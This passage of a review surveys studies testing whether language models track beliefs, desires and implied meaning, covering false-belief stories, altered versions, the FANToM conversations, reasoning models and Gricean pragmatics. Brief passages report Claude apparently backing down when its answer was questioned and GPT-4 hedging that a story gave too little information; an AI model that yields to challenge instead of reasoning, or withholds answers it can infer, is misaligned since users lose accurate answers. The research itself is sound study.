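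*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* argues that if word statistics fully explained performance on these stories, theory of mind could in principle come from exposure to language alone. If they explained it only partly, that would suggest something else contributes, such as experience outside language or an innate ability. The second inference is less secure, because the models are imperfect learners and may have failed to extract information about beliefs that text contains. Their performance therefore shows only the minimum that language can teach.

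### Larger models and further training

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same passages to 17 newer open models (2024 to 2026) with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters. The models came from the OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, K2-V2, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 families. Larger models did better when the character was mistaken and worse when she was not. The table shows this for OLMo 2 base models of four sizes. Each figure is the share of correct answers to 48 passages.

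| The character, and the verb at the end | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missed the move, "goes" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| missed the move, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| saw the move, "goes" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| saw the move, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

The last row shows that the 13-billion-parameter model usually named the original place after "thinks", even when the character had watched the move. It did so in 94% of the passages where she was mistaken and 81% of those where she was not, so her knowledge changed the rate by only 13 percentage points.

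The same subtraction measures the effect of model size more fairly. With "goes", the character's knowledge changed the answers by 2 points in the smallest model, then by 4, 44 and 58 points as the models got larger. With "thinks", the figures were 4, 25, 13 and 33. Apart from the drop from 25 to 13, larger models' answers depended more on what the character had seen. But larger models were also more inclined to assume that she was wrong, which is why scores on true beliefs fell.

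Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that a model should be credited with theory of mind only if it does equally well whether the character's belief is true or false. Adults don't quite meet this standard, since they also did somewhat worse on the true-belief passages. But their gap was much smaller than the models', so the objection to the models still holds.

The researchers expected instruction tuning to help because companies reward these models for responding to what a user wants. People face a similar pressure to cooperate in conversation, and this pressure might encourage both people and models to take another's point of view. Instruction-tuned models were more accurate than base models overall, and they improved somewhat on the false-belief passages with "goes", where improvement was most needed. Reasoning models were also more accurate overall, but they did worse on those passages and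 depended even more on the verb.

The finding about reasoning models needs some caution because the researchers measured the probability of the next word without letting the models write out any reasoning first. The result shows how the extra training changed a model's first guess, which may be quite different from the answer it would give after reasoning.

### When the ability appears during training

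The developers of OLMo 2 and Pythia have published copies of their models saved at many points in training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used these copies to track performance on the 192 passages during training. The Pythia models, which had trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models or less, stayed at chance regardless of size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, despite training on much more text than Pythia. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters rose above chance, and only late in the first stage of training. Apparently, a model must be large enough and train on enough text to perform above chance.

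Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones long before it did better than chance on false-belief tests. Its accuracy on grammar then stayed stable, while its accuracy on beliefs kept fluctuating. This fits the distinction between formal and functional competence, but it doesn't show that the model needs formal competence to acquire functional competence.

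Rivière and colleagues also tested the models on plain facts, since a reader who has lost track of the wine can't work out where David thinks it is. They had the models complete sentences about where an object was at the start and end of a story, and who had put it in each place. The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to answer these questions before the ones about beliefs, and answered them more accurately. If it had done well on beliefs but couldn't say where anything was, there would have been good reason to suspect that it was using a shortcut instead of following the story.

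Other answers were inconsistent. The model could usually say that Marta had moved the wine to the fridge, but it tended to name her, not David, as the person who had put it in the garage. When the passage ended with where Marta thought the wine was, the model favoured the garage, although she had moved the wine herself. It was especially likely to make this mistake when David falsely believed the wine was still in the garage.

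These mistakes weaken the case that the model works out beliefs from what each person has done and seen. David is wrong about where the wine is because he put it in the garage and didn't see Marta move it, while Marta is right because she moved it. A model that can predict David's error but can't identify who put the wine in the garage seems to have learned several separate regularities. Rivière and colleagues similarly suggest that there may be a collection of overlapping sensitivities rather than one ability.

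Later training improved the 13-billion-parameter model most on the false-belief passages with "goes". Rivière and colleagues consider these passages the most informative, because the real location is the wrong answer and the verb gives no hint that the character is mistaken. But the later training did not remove the effect of "thinks".

### Language and children's reasoning about beliefs

These results bear on earlier research on children, in which several studies linked progress on false-belief tasks to language. Kosinski cites evidence that children who take part in family discussions, and who know more words for mental states, tend to do better on these tasks, and that people with very little exposure to language develop theory of mind late. Grammar may matter too. In "Maxi thinks that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard", the whole sentence is true although the part after "that" is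 false. A child who has mastered such sentences has a way to represent a belief without endorsing it.

Causation could run in either direction, since a child who understands other people may learn more from talking with them. Researchers have therefore also run training studies, in which they teach children relevant language and test whether their reasoning about beliefs improves. Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe the evidence as partly causal, while Trott and colleagues more cautiously say that language can improve the ability and that not all the findings are causal.

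Language models provide evidence that psychologists could not get from children, because children never learn from words alone. They also see faces, make mistakes, and find that someone has moved their things while they were away. The base models in these studies learned only from text, and some of them still became sensitive to what a character knew, so exposure to language can be enough to produce some of this sensitivity.

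Children may acquire the ability to track mistaken beliefs differently. The models learned from far more language than a person encounters in a lifetime, but did worse than adults. Children manage with much less language, and may make up the difference through social experience, innate abilities or both. The studies of open models can't show which, because none of the models went through anything like a child's development.

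### Newer and larger models

The open models are much smaller than the leading ones. The largest in the studies by Trott and colleagues and by Kouwenhoven and colleagues have about 70 billion parameters, whereas GPT-4, a model from 2023, has 1.7 trillion according to an estimate that Street and colleagues cite. Trott and colleagues left out the leading closed models because their developers reveal too little about how they are made, and acknowledge that these models would plausibly do better. We therefore can't infer from the best score of 74.5% how well a current chatbot would do.

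*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) found that GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on false beliefs. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared GPT-5 (2025) with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (both 2024) on a task that the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom gave to adults in 2007. The task measures the curse of knowledge, the tendency to let what we know affect our estimate of what others know. A character leaves an object in a blue container, and it ends up somewhere else while she is away. The model has to estimate how likely she is to look in each container.

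GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100% in all three versions of the task, however much reasoning the researchers allowed it. GPT-4o gave it 43% when the reader does not know where the object has gone and about 77% when the reader does, which is the opposite of the usual bias. GPT-5 also did better than people on the false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), while Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) did worse than people.

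A model with no curse of knowledge is more accurate than people but less like them, so it does worse if the standard is matching human behaviour.

The blue container was the right answer in all three versions, so a model could also have scored 100% by naming the place where the character left the object. The same rule gives the right answer about John when Mark moves the cat without John seeing, but the wrong one when John watches him do it.

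## The same stories altered to expose shortcuts

Altering a false-belief story can expose a model that always names the place where the character left an object. If John's basket and Mark's box are made of glass, for example, John will see the cat as soon as he walks in, so the right answer changes from the basket to the box. If the only change is that it was raining that day, the answer should stay the same. A reader who works out what John can see and know will get both versions right. A model that relies on the familiar plot will still answer "basket" when the containers are glass, and one that depends on the exact wording may get the rain version wrong.

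### Glass chests and trusted friends

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered stories from Kosinski's first experiments in eight ways and gave the new versions to GPT-3.5 (2022), the model that had done best in those experiments. In the original story about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled as chocolate, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. Each change should have made the original answer wrong, but GPT-3.5 still preferred it.

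| Change to the story | Probability of the usual, now wrong, belief |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
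| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The result depended partly on how Ullman asked. When the story about the transparent bag continued with Sam's delight at finding it and the words "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 correctly gave "popcorn" a higher probability than "chocolate", 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported a failure here too, but he traced it to a stray double space in the prompt that had made "chocolate" the likelier word. A double space would not change a human reader's view of Sam, so this is further evidence that the model was fragile, but it also shows that a result from a single wording proves little.

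Some of the stories are unclear. The phone call story keeps the original line that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which is hard to reconcile with Mark having told him. But Ullman checked the glass containers story more carefully, and GPT-3.5 still got the answer wrong when John looked around the room, and when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box.

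Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine gets a hundred simple products right, such as 5 × 5, and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its score is above 99%, but the one failure suggests that the machine memorised the answers and never learned to multiply. The comparison works if the altered story requires the same method as the original, but the failure may have another cause if the altered story also requires something else.

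*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) applied Ullman's changes more systematically. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioners. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (2023) each answered only 18.8% of the questions about transparent containers correctly. Guessing between the two options would have scored about 50%, so the label must have been misleading them.

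### From seeing to knowing

Defenders of the models can reply that a story about a transparent bag also tests physical knowledge, which would be an auxiliary task demand. The model has to know that people can see through clear plastic, and that someone who reads a label on a clear bag will see what is inside. Ullman acknowledged that the errors with "on" and "in" might come from a poor understanding of the scene.

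Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this reply by supplying the possible missing steps one at a time. In one of their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They ran each version of each story 20 times on 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

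| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She recognises what the label says instead | – | 27% |
| She visualises what is inside instead | – | 56% |

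Explaining transparency made no difference, so the models didn't fail because they lacked knowledge of clear plastic. Mentioning that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat, and GPT-4 improved most when the story added that she recognises the contents. The last two rows rule out some less interesting explanations for the improvement, such as the longer text or the mere mention of Anna's thoughts.

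Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because it did well on their reworded stories, which resemble the classic ones no more closely than the versions it failed. They also conclude that it lacked a robust theory of mind, since that ability includes working out what someone knows from what she is looking at. The second conclusion seems safer, because a story in which Anna recognises the ice cream practically states her belief. The 90% result therefore shows that GPT-4 could use a belief it was given, but not that it could work one out. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) describes a similar finding from 2024, that models may correctly identify what a character can perceive and still fail to infer what the character believes.

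People also score lower on the altered stories, so the alterations are less trivial than Ullman's title suggests, and comparing models with a perfect reader would be unfair.

### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

The narrator of a written story chooses what to mention, and often reveals who knows what. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses 256 conversations, in which people seldom announce what somebody else has missed. An older language model wrote the conversations, and human annotators checked them. In each, people come and go during small talk on a topic such as pets or retirement. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee. While she is away, the others learn that Linda's new dog is a golden retriever, and nobody repeats this when Kailey gets back.

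The model reads everything, so it knows the breed although Kailey does not. It then has to answer several kinds of question:

- **Belief.** What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
- **Answerability.** Who could correctly answer the question about the dog's breed? The model gives a list of names, then a yes or no for each person.
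- **Information access.** Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? This has the same two formats, but now the question itself contains the fact.

The answers to all these questions depend on who was present when the breed came up. Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" when it gets some of them right and others wrong. In their strictest comparison with people, a set of questions counts as solved only if every answer is right. The set excludes the belief question that the model answers in its own words.

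The June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the right belief 73.3% of the time, but listed exactly the right people for the answerability question only 37.8% of the time. It solved 12.3% of the sets, and 26.6% when Kim and colleagues told it to think step by step, while people solved 87.5%.

That human figure comes from eleven computer science students who answered 32 sets between them and got 28 fully right. With so few sets, the true rate for such students could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. Kim and colleagues also didn't ask the students the yes-or-no questions, which they considered redundant for anyone who had already listed the names. This probably helped the students only a little. They were right on 94% of the belief questions and 91% of each kind of list, so if their mistakes had been scattered at random, they would have got about 77% of sets fully right. They did better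 than that because their mistakes tended to fall in the same few sets, so they would probably have failed few additional sets if asked further questions about the same facts.

### The same test in 2026

In a 2026 rerun of FANToM, GPT-5.5 solved 67.4% of the sets, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro (all 2026) each solved more than 60%. A set contains nearly twelve questions on average. If mistakes were independent, a model would have to answer about 84% of single questions correctly to match GPT-4's score, and about 97% to match GPT-5.5's. The newer models still scored well below people on questions that ask for a list of names, and did better when choosing between two stated beliefs.

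The comparison with 2023 is rough. The rerun used a sample of 174 sets, a fifth of the benchmark, and a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, graded the answers. Kim and colleagues used fixed text-matching rules, which can mark a correct answer wrong if its wording is unusual, so some of the improvement may come from the change in grading. The test has also been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it.

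Some of the official answers are wrong or at least doubtful. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, Nina arrives, and Collin greets Nina as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there. A model answered that he believes she does know, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. It was marked wrong, though its reading may be the better one. A model that disagrees with one faulty official answer fails the whole set, but so would a person who read the scene the same way.

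Other mistakes were real. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew about Josue's volunteering in Ecuador, although Nathaniel joined after Josue had described it. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake when it left Cash off a list of people who knew something he had heard, apparently because he had never explicitly shown that he knew it.

Most FANToM questions require a record of who was present for each remark, which a program could keep without any concept of belief. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) suggests checking for this by translating each story into a formal language for planning problems and letting a program keep track of events. If this solves a benchmark, the benchmark may mainly test whether a model can parse a text and follow what happens. Any mistakes that remain are better evidence that the model has trouble with beliefs. Keeping track of who has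 heard what is a large part of understanding a group conversation, but Collin's confusion about Nina is a case where an attendance record is not enough.

### Whether writing out the reasoning helps

GPT-4's score on FANToM doubled when it was told to think step by step, which reasoning models do without being told. Two studies from 2026 examined whether such reasoning keeps a model from failing when a story is altered.

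In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote seven basic stories and altered each in up to ten ways, producing 1,088 questions including controls. In one altered story, Esther gets a present from her parents, who are sure she will like it. She has told them that the only sweets she enjoys are chocolate truffles, and that she doesn't even like licorice. The box contains licorice, but she should expect truffles. Nickel and colleagues tested six open-weight models: Llama 2 70B, Vicuna 33B, Mixtral 8x7B and Yi 34B (all 2023), and Llama 3 70B and DBRX (both 2024). None was a reasoning model, so the researchers prompted them to write down the character's belief after every sentence.

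The table gives the models' average accuracy for some of the alterations.

| Version of the story | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67% | 90% |
| Irrelevant details added | 67% | 79% |
| Transparent container | 39% | 44% |
| Information from a known trickster | 36% | 61% |
| "On" in place of "in" | 33% | 24% |
| Label the character cannot interpret | 35% | 27% |
| Belief inferred from someone's likes, as with Esther | 38% | 26% |
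| All questions | 50% | 54% |

The column of direct answers matches what we would expect if the models were recognising a plot. Irrelevant details, which should not change the answer, hardly affected accuracy, while most changes that required different reasoning lowered it considerably. The one clear exception was questions about the belief of another character, such as the one who moved the object. These were no harder than the unaltered stories.

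Written steps helped most with the stories about a trickster and the unaltered ones, but made some of the other stories harder. Each model seems to have answered only about 14 questions or fewer of each kind, so one answer could change its score by seven percentage points or more, and the smaller differences mean little. Nickel and colleagues also didn't test people. They found that models which wrote down the right sequence of beliefs were more likely to answer correctly. They take this to suggest that the models rely on what they write, but easy stories would also tend to produce both good steps and correct answers.

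De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested models trained to reason: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini (all 2025), and a version of Claude with reasoning switched on or off. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, because the originals had been public long enough to appear in training data. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without. The other three scored between 9 and 9.5.

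De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, rather than giving it a new kind of ability. In one of their examples, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer to toys and pointed out that he had just put them there. This fits their explanation, but Claude treated the question as a challenge ("You're right to question this!") and may have just backed down, which gives the right answer when there are only two plausible ones and the first was wrong. Still, it gave good reasons for the change. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that the proper comparison would be with the base model Claude came from, which is not the same as Claude with its reasoning switched off.

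All of the models did badly on two of the stories. In one, Lin moves a flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium while Adu is at school. In the other, he moves it from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. Adu should be able to see the flower when he returns, but only GPT-5 got any credit, and only for the aquarium. Claude's reasoning about the chest called it "a classic false belief task", which looks very much like the shortcut that Ullman suspected. De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that one has to picture the room to notice the difference. The way the story is written may also have contributed, because Adu only enters the room, whereas in Ullman's version with "on", John looks around it before the question about what he thinks. No people answered the new questions, so we don't know how they would read the story.

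Reasoning can also replace one kind of mistake with another. De Haan and colleagues reproduce 2025 results on reworded stories in the style of Sally and Anne, along with FANToM scores for whole question sets. An effort setting controls how long the model o3-mini (2025) reasons.

| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs | FANToM sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024), no reasoning | 38.5% | 80.5% | 11.1% |
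| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 1.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 100% | 36% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 77% | 59.5% | 37.9% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini got nearly all the false-belief questions right and most of the true-belief questions wrong, while its average stayed at 64%. It had become much more likely to assume that a character was mistaken. Testing it only on false beliefs would have suggested that more reasoning had almost perfected its theory of mind. By contrast, o1 improved on true beliefs as its effort increased. But Kim and colleagues had seen a pattern similar to o3-mini's in 2023, when answering step by step made most models less likely to credit people with knowing things they had missed, and more likely to leave out people who did know.

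### Predicting an action and working backwards from it

The tests so far mostly concern what someone knows. People also explain actions by what someone wants and how much effort the action takes. Suppose Jason is standing next to a closed box, fifty steps from a covered basket. He thinks the box contains only oranges and the basket only apples. If he likes apples and dislikes oranges, he will probably walk to the basket, but if he likes both, he will choose the box because it is closer.

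A simple model of this reasoning gives each action a utility, which is the value of what the person expects to get minus the effort of getting it. Suppose a fruit Jason likes is worth 10 to him, a fruit he dislikes is worth 0, and walking to the basket subtracts 3. If he likes only apples, the box is worth 0 and the basket is worth 10 − 3 = 7. If he likes both fruits, the box is worth 10 and the basket is still worth 7. His belief determines what he expects to find, his desire determines what that is worth, and changing either one or the distance can change what he does. Since people don't always choose the best option, the model usually turns these utilities into probabilities of choosing each action.

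An observer who sees what Jason does can run the model backwards to infer what he wants. Bayes' rule gives the method:

$$P(\text{desire} \mid \text{action, belief}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{desire, belief}) \times P(\text{desire})$$

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be scaled until they add up to 1. The formula assumes that what Jason likes doesn't depend on what he thinks is in the containers. Suppose that he is equally likely to like only apples, only oranges or both, and that he would walk to the basket with a probability of 90% in the first case and 5% in each of the others. If he walks, the probability that he likes only apples is

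0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.90

If he opens the box beside him, that probability falls to 5%, and the other two possibilities are each 47.5% likely. The long walk reveals more about his tastes because he is unlikely to have made it without a reason. A reader can treat a message the same way, as an action that is more likely under some combinations of belief and desire than others.

If a model has a theory of this kind, its predictions should fit its explanations, and the theory should carry over from fruit to other subjects. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The approach requires the model to be consistent with itself, but not to reason as people do.

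They began with Jason's containers and tested all 243 combinations of what he believes, what he likes and what the containers hold. GPT-4o's predictions matched rules that combined beliefs, desires and effort better than they matched simpler rules that left some of these out. The test was easy because the full rules have Jason open the nearby box 85% of the time. Still, GPT-4o agreed less with a rule that always chose the box, so it must have predicted the basket in some of the cases where the full rules do.

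Muchovej and colleagues then set the same problem at a film festival abroad, with genres in place of fruits and a wait in place of the walk. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. The character has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or a mixture, and likes one or both genres. Every situation with the containers has a counterpart at the festival, so a model that applied the same theory to both should give matching answers.

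They measured the match by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they show no such pattern.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between containers and cinema |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | .48 |
| The beliefs, from the action and desires | .78 |
| The desires, from the action and beliefs | .18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | .39 |

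Only GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs carried over well between equivalent situations. Its conclusions about a person's taste in fruit barely predicted its conclusions about taste in films in the equivalent situation. Most of the tests that made language models look good at theory of mind concern beliefs, so this weakness could easily have been missed.

The two problems may not be quite equivalent, however. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a box that contains both, but someone who dislikes romance has to sit through the romantic half of a mixed film. Waiting an hour and a half may also bother people more than walking fifty steps. A sensible person might therefore answer the two problems differently in some cases, and Muchovej and colleagues did not measure how closely people's answers would match. The correlation probably shouldn't be expected to be perfect, but these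 differences seem too small to explain one as low as .18.

Their last test avoids this problem because it stays within one setting. They used Bayes' rule to calculate which beliefs and desires GPT-4o's action predictions implied, then compared these with the ones it inferred when asked directly. A more lenient check accepted any inferred desire, even one no human would suggest, as long as it led GPT-4o to predict the action it was supposed to explain. For example, if GPT-4o inferred that a character who waited for the later film liked action films, they gave it that desire and the character's beliefs and checked whether it predicted the wait. GPT-4o fell short of the consistency they expected on both checks, in both the container and cinema settings.

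These results are evidence against the idea that GPT-4o used one general theory to predict and explain behaviour. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to behave similarly, but they tested only GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, in November 2024.

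## Tests of what a speaker means beyond the words

A remark is an action, like Jason's walk to the distant basket, and listeners look for the reason someone would make it to this person at this moment. The most likely reason may be quite different from the literal meaning of the words.

### Grice's maxims

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagined two people discussing a friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other answers that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The second speaker suggests something beyond what the words say, perhaps that the friend is easily tempted by money or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature.

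His explanation starts from the idea that conversation is normally cooperative. Each person says what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point, which Grice called the cooperative principle. He listed more specific maxims under four headings:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
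- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Speakers don't always follow the maxims. A liar breaks one secretly, and someone who says "my lips are sealed" openly declines to cooperate. Two maxims can also conflict, as when a speaker can't answer fully without guessing. Implicatures typically arise when a speaker flouts a maxim, or breaks it so blatantly that the listener is bound to notice.

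The colleague who was due at eight can interpret "Nice of you to turn up" this way. He knows he is forty minutes late and that the writer knows it too, so she can hardly believe his arrival was kind. She can't be trying to deceive him either, because the facts are obvious to both. If she is still cooperating, she must mean something else, most obviously that she is annoyed. Each step relies on a judgement about what she believes or intends, which is why researchers use implicatures to test theory of mind.

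### A listener who reasons about a speaker

The rational speech act model expresses such reasoning as probabilities. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) explains it with the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies." This is literally true even if Alex ate all of them, but most listeners take it to mean that he didn't eat them all.

The model begins with an imaginary literal listener, who only rules out meanings that would make the sentence false. A speaker chooses words that would lead this listener to the right meaning. The pragmatic listener, who represents real listeners, then works backwards from the words to what such a speaker probably meant. If *u* is the utterance and *m* the meaning, the three steps are

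$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](m) \times P(m)$$

$$S_1(u \mid m) \propto \exp\big(\alpha \times (\ln L_0(m \mid u) - \text{cost}(u))\big)$$

$$L_1(m \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid m) \times P(m)$$

In the first line, ⟦*u*⟧(*m*) is 1 if the utterance is literally true when *m* is the case and 0 if it is false, and *P*(*m*) is how likely *m* was before anyone spoke. In the second line, the cost is higher for utterances that take more effort, such as long ones, and *α* controls how consistently the speaker picks the best utterance.

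Suppose there were four cookies, and Alex was equally likely to have eaten any number from none to four. The speaker can say that he ate none, some or all of them. For simplicity, assume that every cost is 0 and *α* is 1. If Alex ate all four, the literal listener would infer the right number with probability 1 after hearing "all" and 0.25 after hearing "some". The speaker therefore says "some" with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. If Alex ate one, two or three, "some" is the only true option.

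| Cookies eaten | Literal listener after "some" | Chance that the speaker says "some" | Pragmatic listener after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 31.25% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 31.25% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | 31.25% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 6.25% |

The last figure is 0.2 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) = 0.0625. The pragmatic listener thinks it unlikely that Alex ate all the cookies, because a speaker who knew this would probably have said so. With *α* at 2, the probability falls to about 0.019. Implicatures can therefore vary in strength in this model, whereas traditional accounts treat them as either present or absent.

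It also depends on what the listener already believed. If the listener believes Alex eats all four cookies 80% of the time and each smaller number 5% of the time, the same calculation gives a 71% chance that he ate all four. That seems too high, since many people who heard "some" would conclude that he had left a few this time.

Someone also has to list what the speaker could have said instead. Researchers often write these lists by hand, which isn't practical for open-ended conversation. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, had language models propose the alternatives. The models did this reliably, but when they also had to assess the alternatives, they were better at intuitive judgements than at the technical ones that theories of pragmatics require.

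The basic model cannot interpret irony at all, as Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) point out in *(RSA)²*. If someone says "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, the literal listener gives the meaning "terrible" a probability of zero, and it stays at zero through the later steps. Their solution is to let the listener consider several rhetorical strategies, such as literal speech, irony and exaggeration. With *r* for the strategy and *c* for the context, the listener averages over them:

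$$L_1(m \mid u, c) = \sum_{r} L_1(m \mid u, c, r) \times P(r \mid u, c)$$

This version's interpretations closely matched people's on earlier data about prices and the weather. But suppose the colleague who was late thinks the message is 90% likely to be ironic, and that it would express annoyance if ironic and thanks if literal. The formula then gives annoyance a probability of 90%, the number he started with. Recognising irony is the hard part, and the formula takes the probability of irony as given.

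### Tests of 2022 and 2023

In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) gave seven models multiple-choice questions that 374 people had also answered. In one, Leslie asks Jane in a coffee shop about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies that the latte is unbelievable. The right answer is that Jane doesn't want to talk about him. One wrong option is a literal reading of her reply, and another, that the man makes unbelievable lattes, only recombines words from the story.

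The smallest models, such as GPT-2 (2019), did no better than chance. The best, Flan-T5 XL and text-davinci-002 (both 2022), came close to people on some kinds of question and, like people, made mostly literal misreadings. The models did worst on irony, flouted maxims and choosing the punchline of a joke. Hu and colleagues note that in all three cases someone violates the listener's expectations, and suggest that the models may not represent those expectations. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, could still fail badly on irony. Given a story in which a teacher says "This one is really sharp" about a pupil who did poorly in the entrance exam, it gave a 99% probability to the reading that the pupil is smart.

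Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, focused on replies that imply yes or no. In one example, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he says "I have to work." For most models, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to "which means no" and "which means yes". On 600 such exchanges, guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

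Base models scored at most 61% without examples in the prompt. Further training to follow varied instructions seemed to help a lot. With five examples in the prompt, a 52-billion-parameter base model from Cohere scored 65.1%, while its instruction-tuned version scored 75.4%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 81.8% without examples and 86.5%, about the human average, with five examples that included written reasoning.

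Writing out its reasoning helped GPT-4 with an exchange in which someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it," which implies that there is one. GPT-4 got this wrong with all six wordings of the prompt when it answered directly, but right with five of the six when it reasoned first.

### Ignorance or caution

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, a 2024 study by James Strachan and colleagues, covered irony, hints and faux pas as well as false beliefs. It also used the "strange stories", short tales about things such as misdirection and white lies. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B (both 2023) in 15 separate chats per test, and about 50 people took each test. They also wrote new versions of the published stories, in case the originals were in the models' training data.

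GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and the strange stories. GPT-3.5 matched people on hints and the strange stories but missed some of the irony. It never mistook a sincere remark for an ironic one. LLaMA2-70B did worse than people on all three.

LLaMA2-70B, however, did best on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. To recognise the faux pas, a reader has to realise that Jill will be hurt and that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new. The key question is whether Lisa knew, and the right answer is no. LLaMA2-70B answered every such question correctly in all but one chat. GPT-4 did worse than people, and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong.

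Both GPT models recognised that the remark would hurt Jill. When asked whether Lisa knew about the curtains, they usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. The researchers considered three explanations: the models couldn't infer what Lisa knew, they inferred several possibilities but couldn't rank them, or they could identify the most likely one but avoided committing to it.

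To find out, they asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 now answered every question correctly, which supports the third explanation. The researchers suggest that its caution came from training meant to stop it from making things up. If so, GPT-4 could infer what Lisa knew, but its caution lowered its original score.

A model that always assumed the speaker was ignorant would also have got every question on the original test right. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know the relevant fact, suggested that they did, or suggested neither. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction between the versions, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers whether or not the remark suggested knowledge, and it claimed in every version that someone had said something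 offensive. Its excellent score on the original test therefore probably came from a bias that happened to suit the questions.

Even when asked only what was likely, GPT-4 still answered that it couldn't tell in 47% of the neutral stories, compared with 9% for people. This is hardly a fault, since those stories gave no evidence either way. But it also gave this answer in 19% of the stories that suggested knowledge, while none of the people did.

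### Guessing a number from a clue

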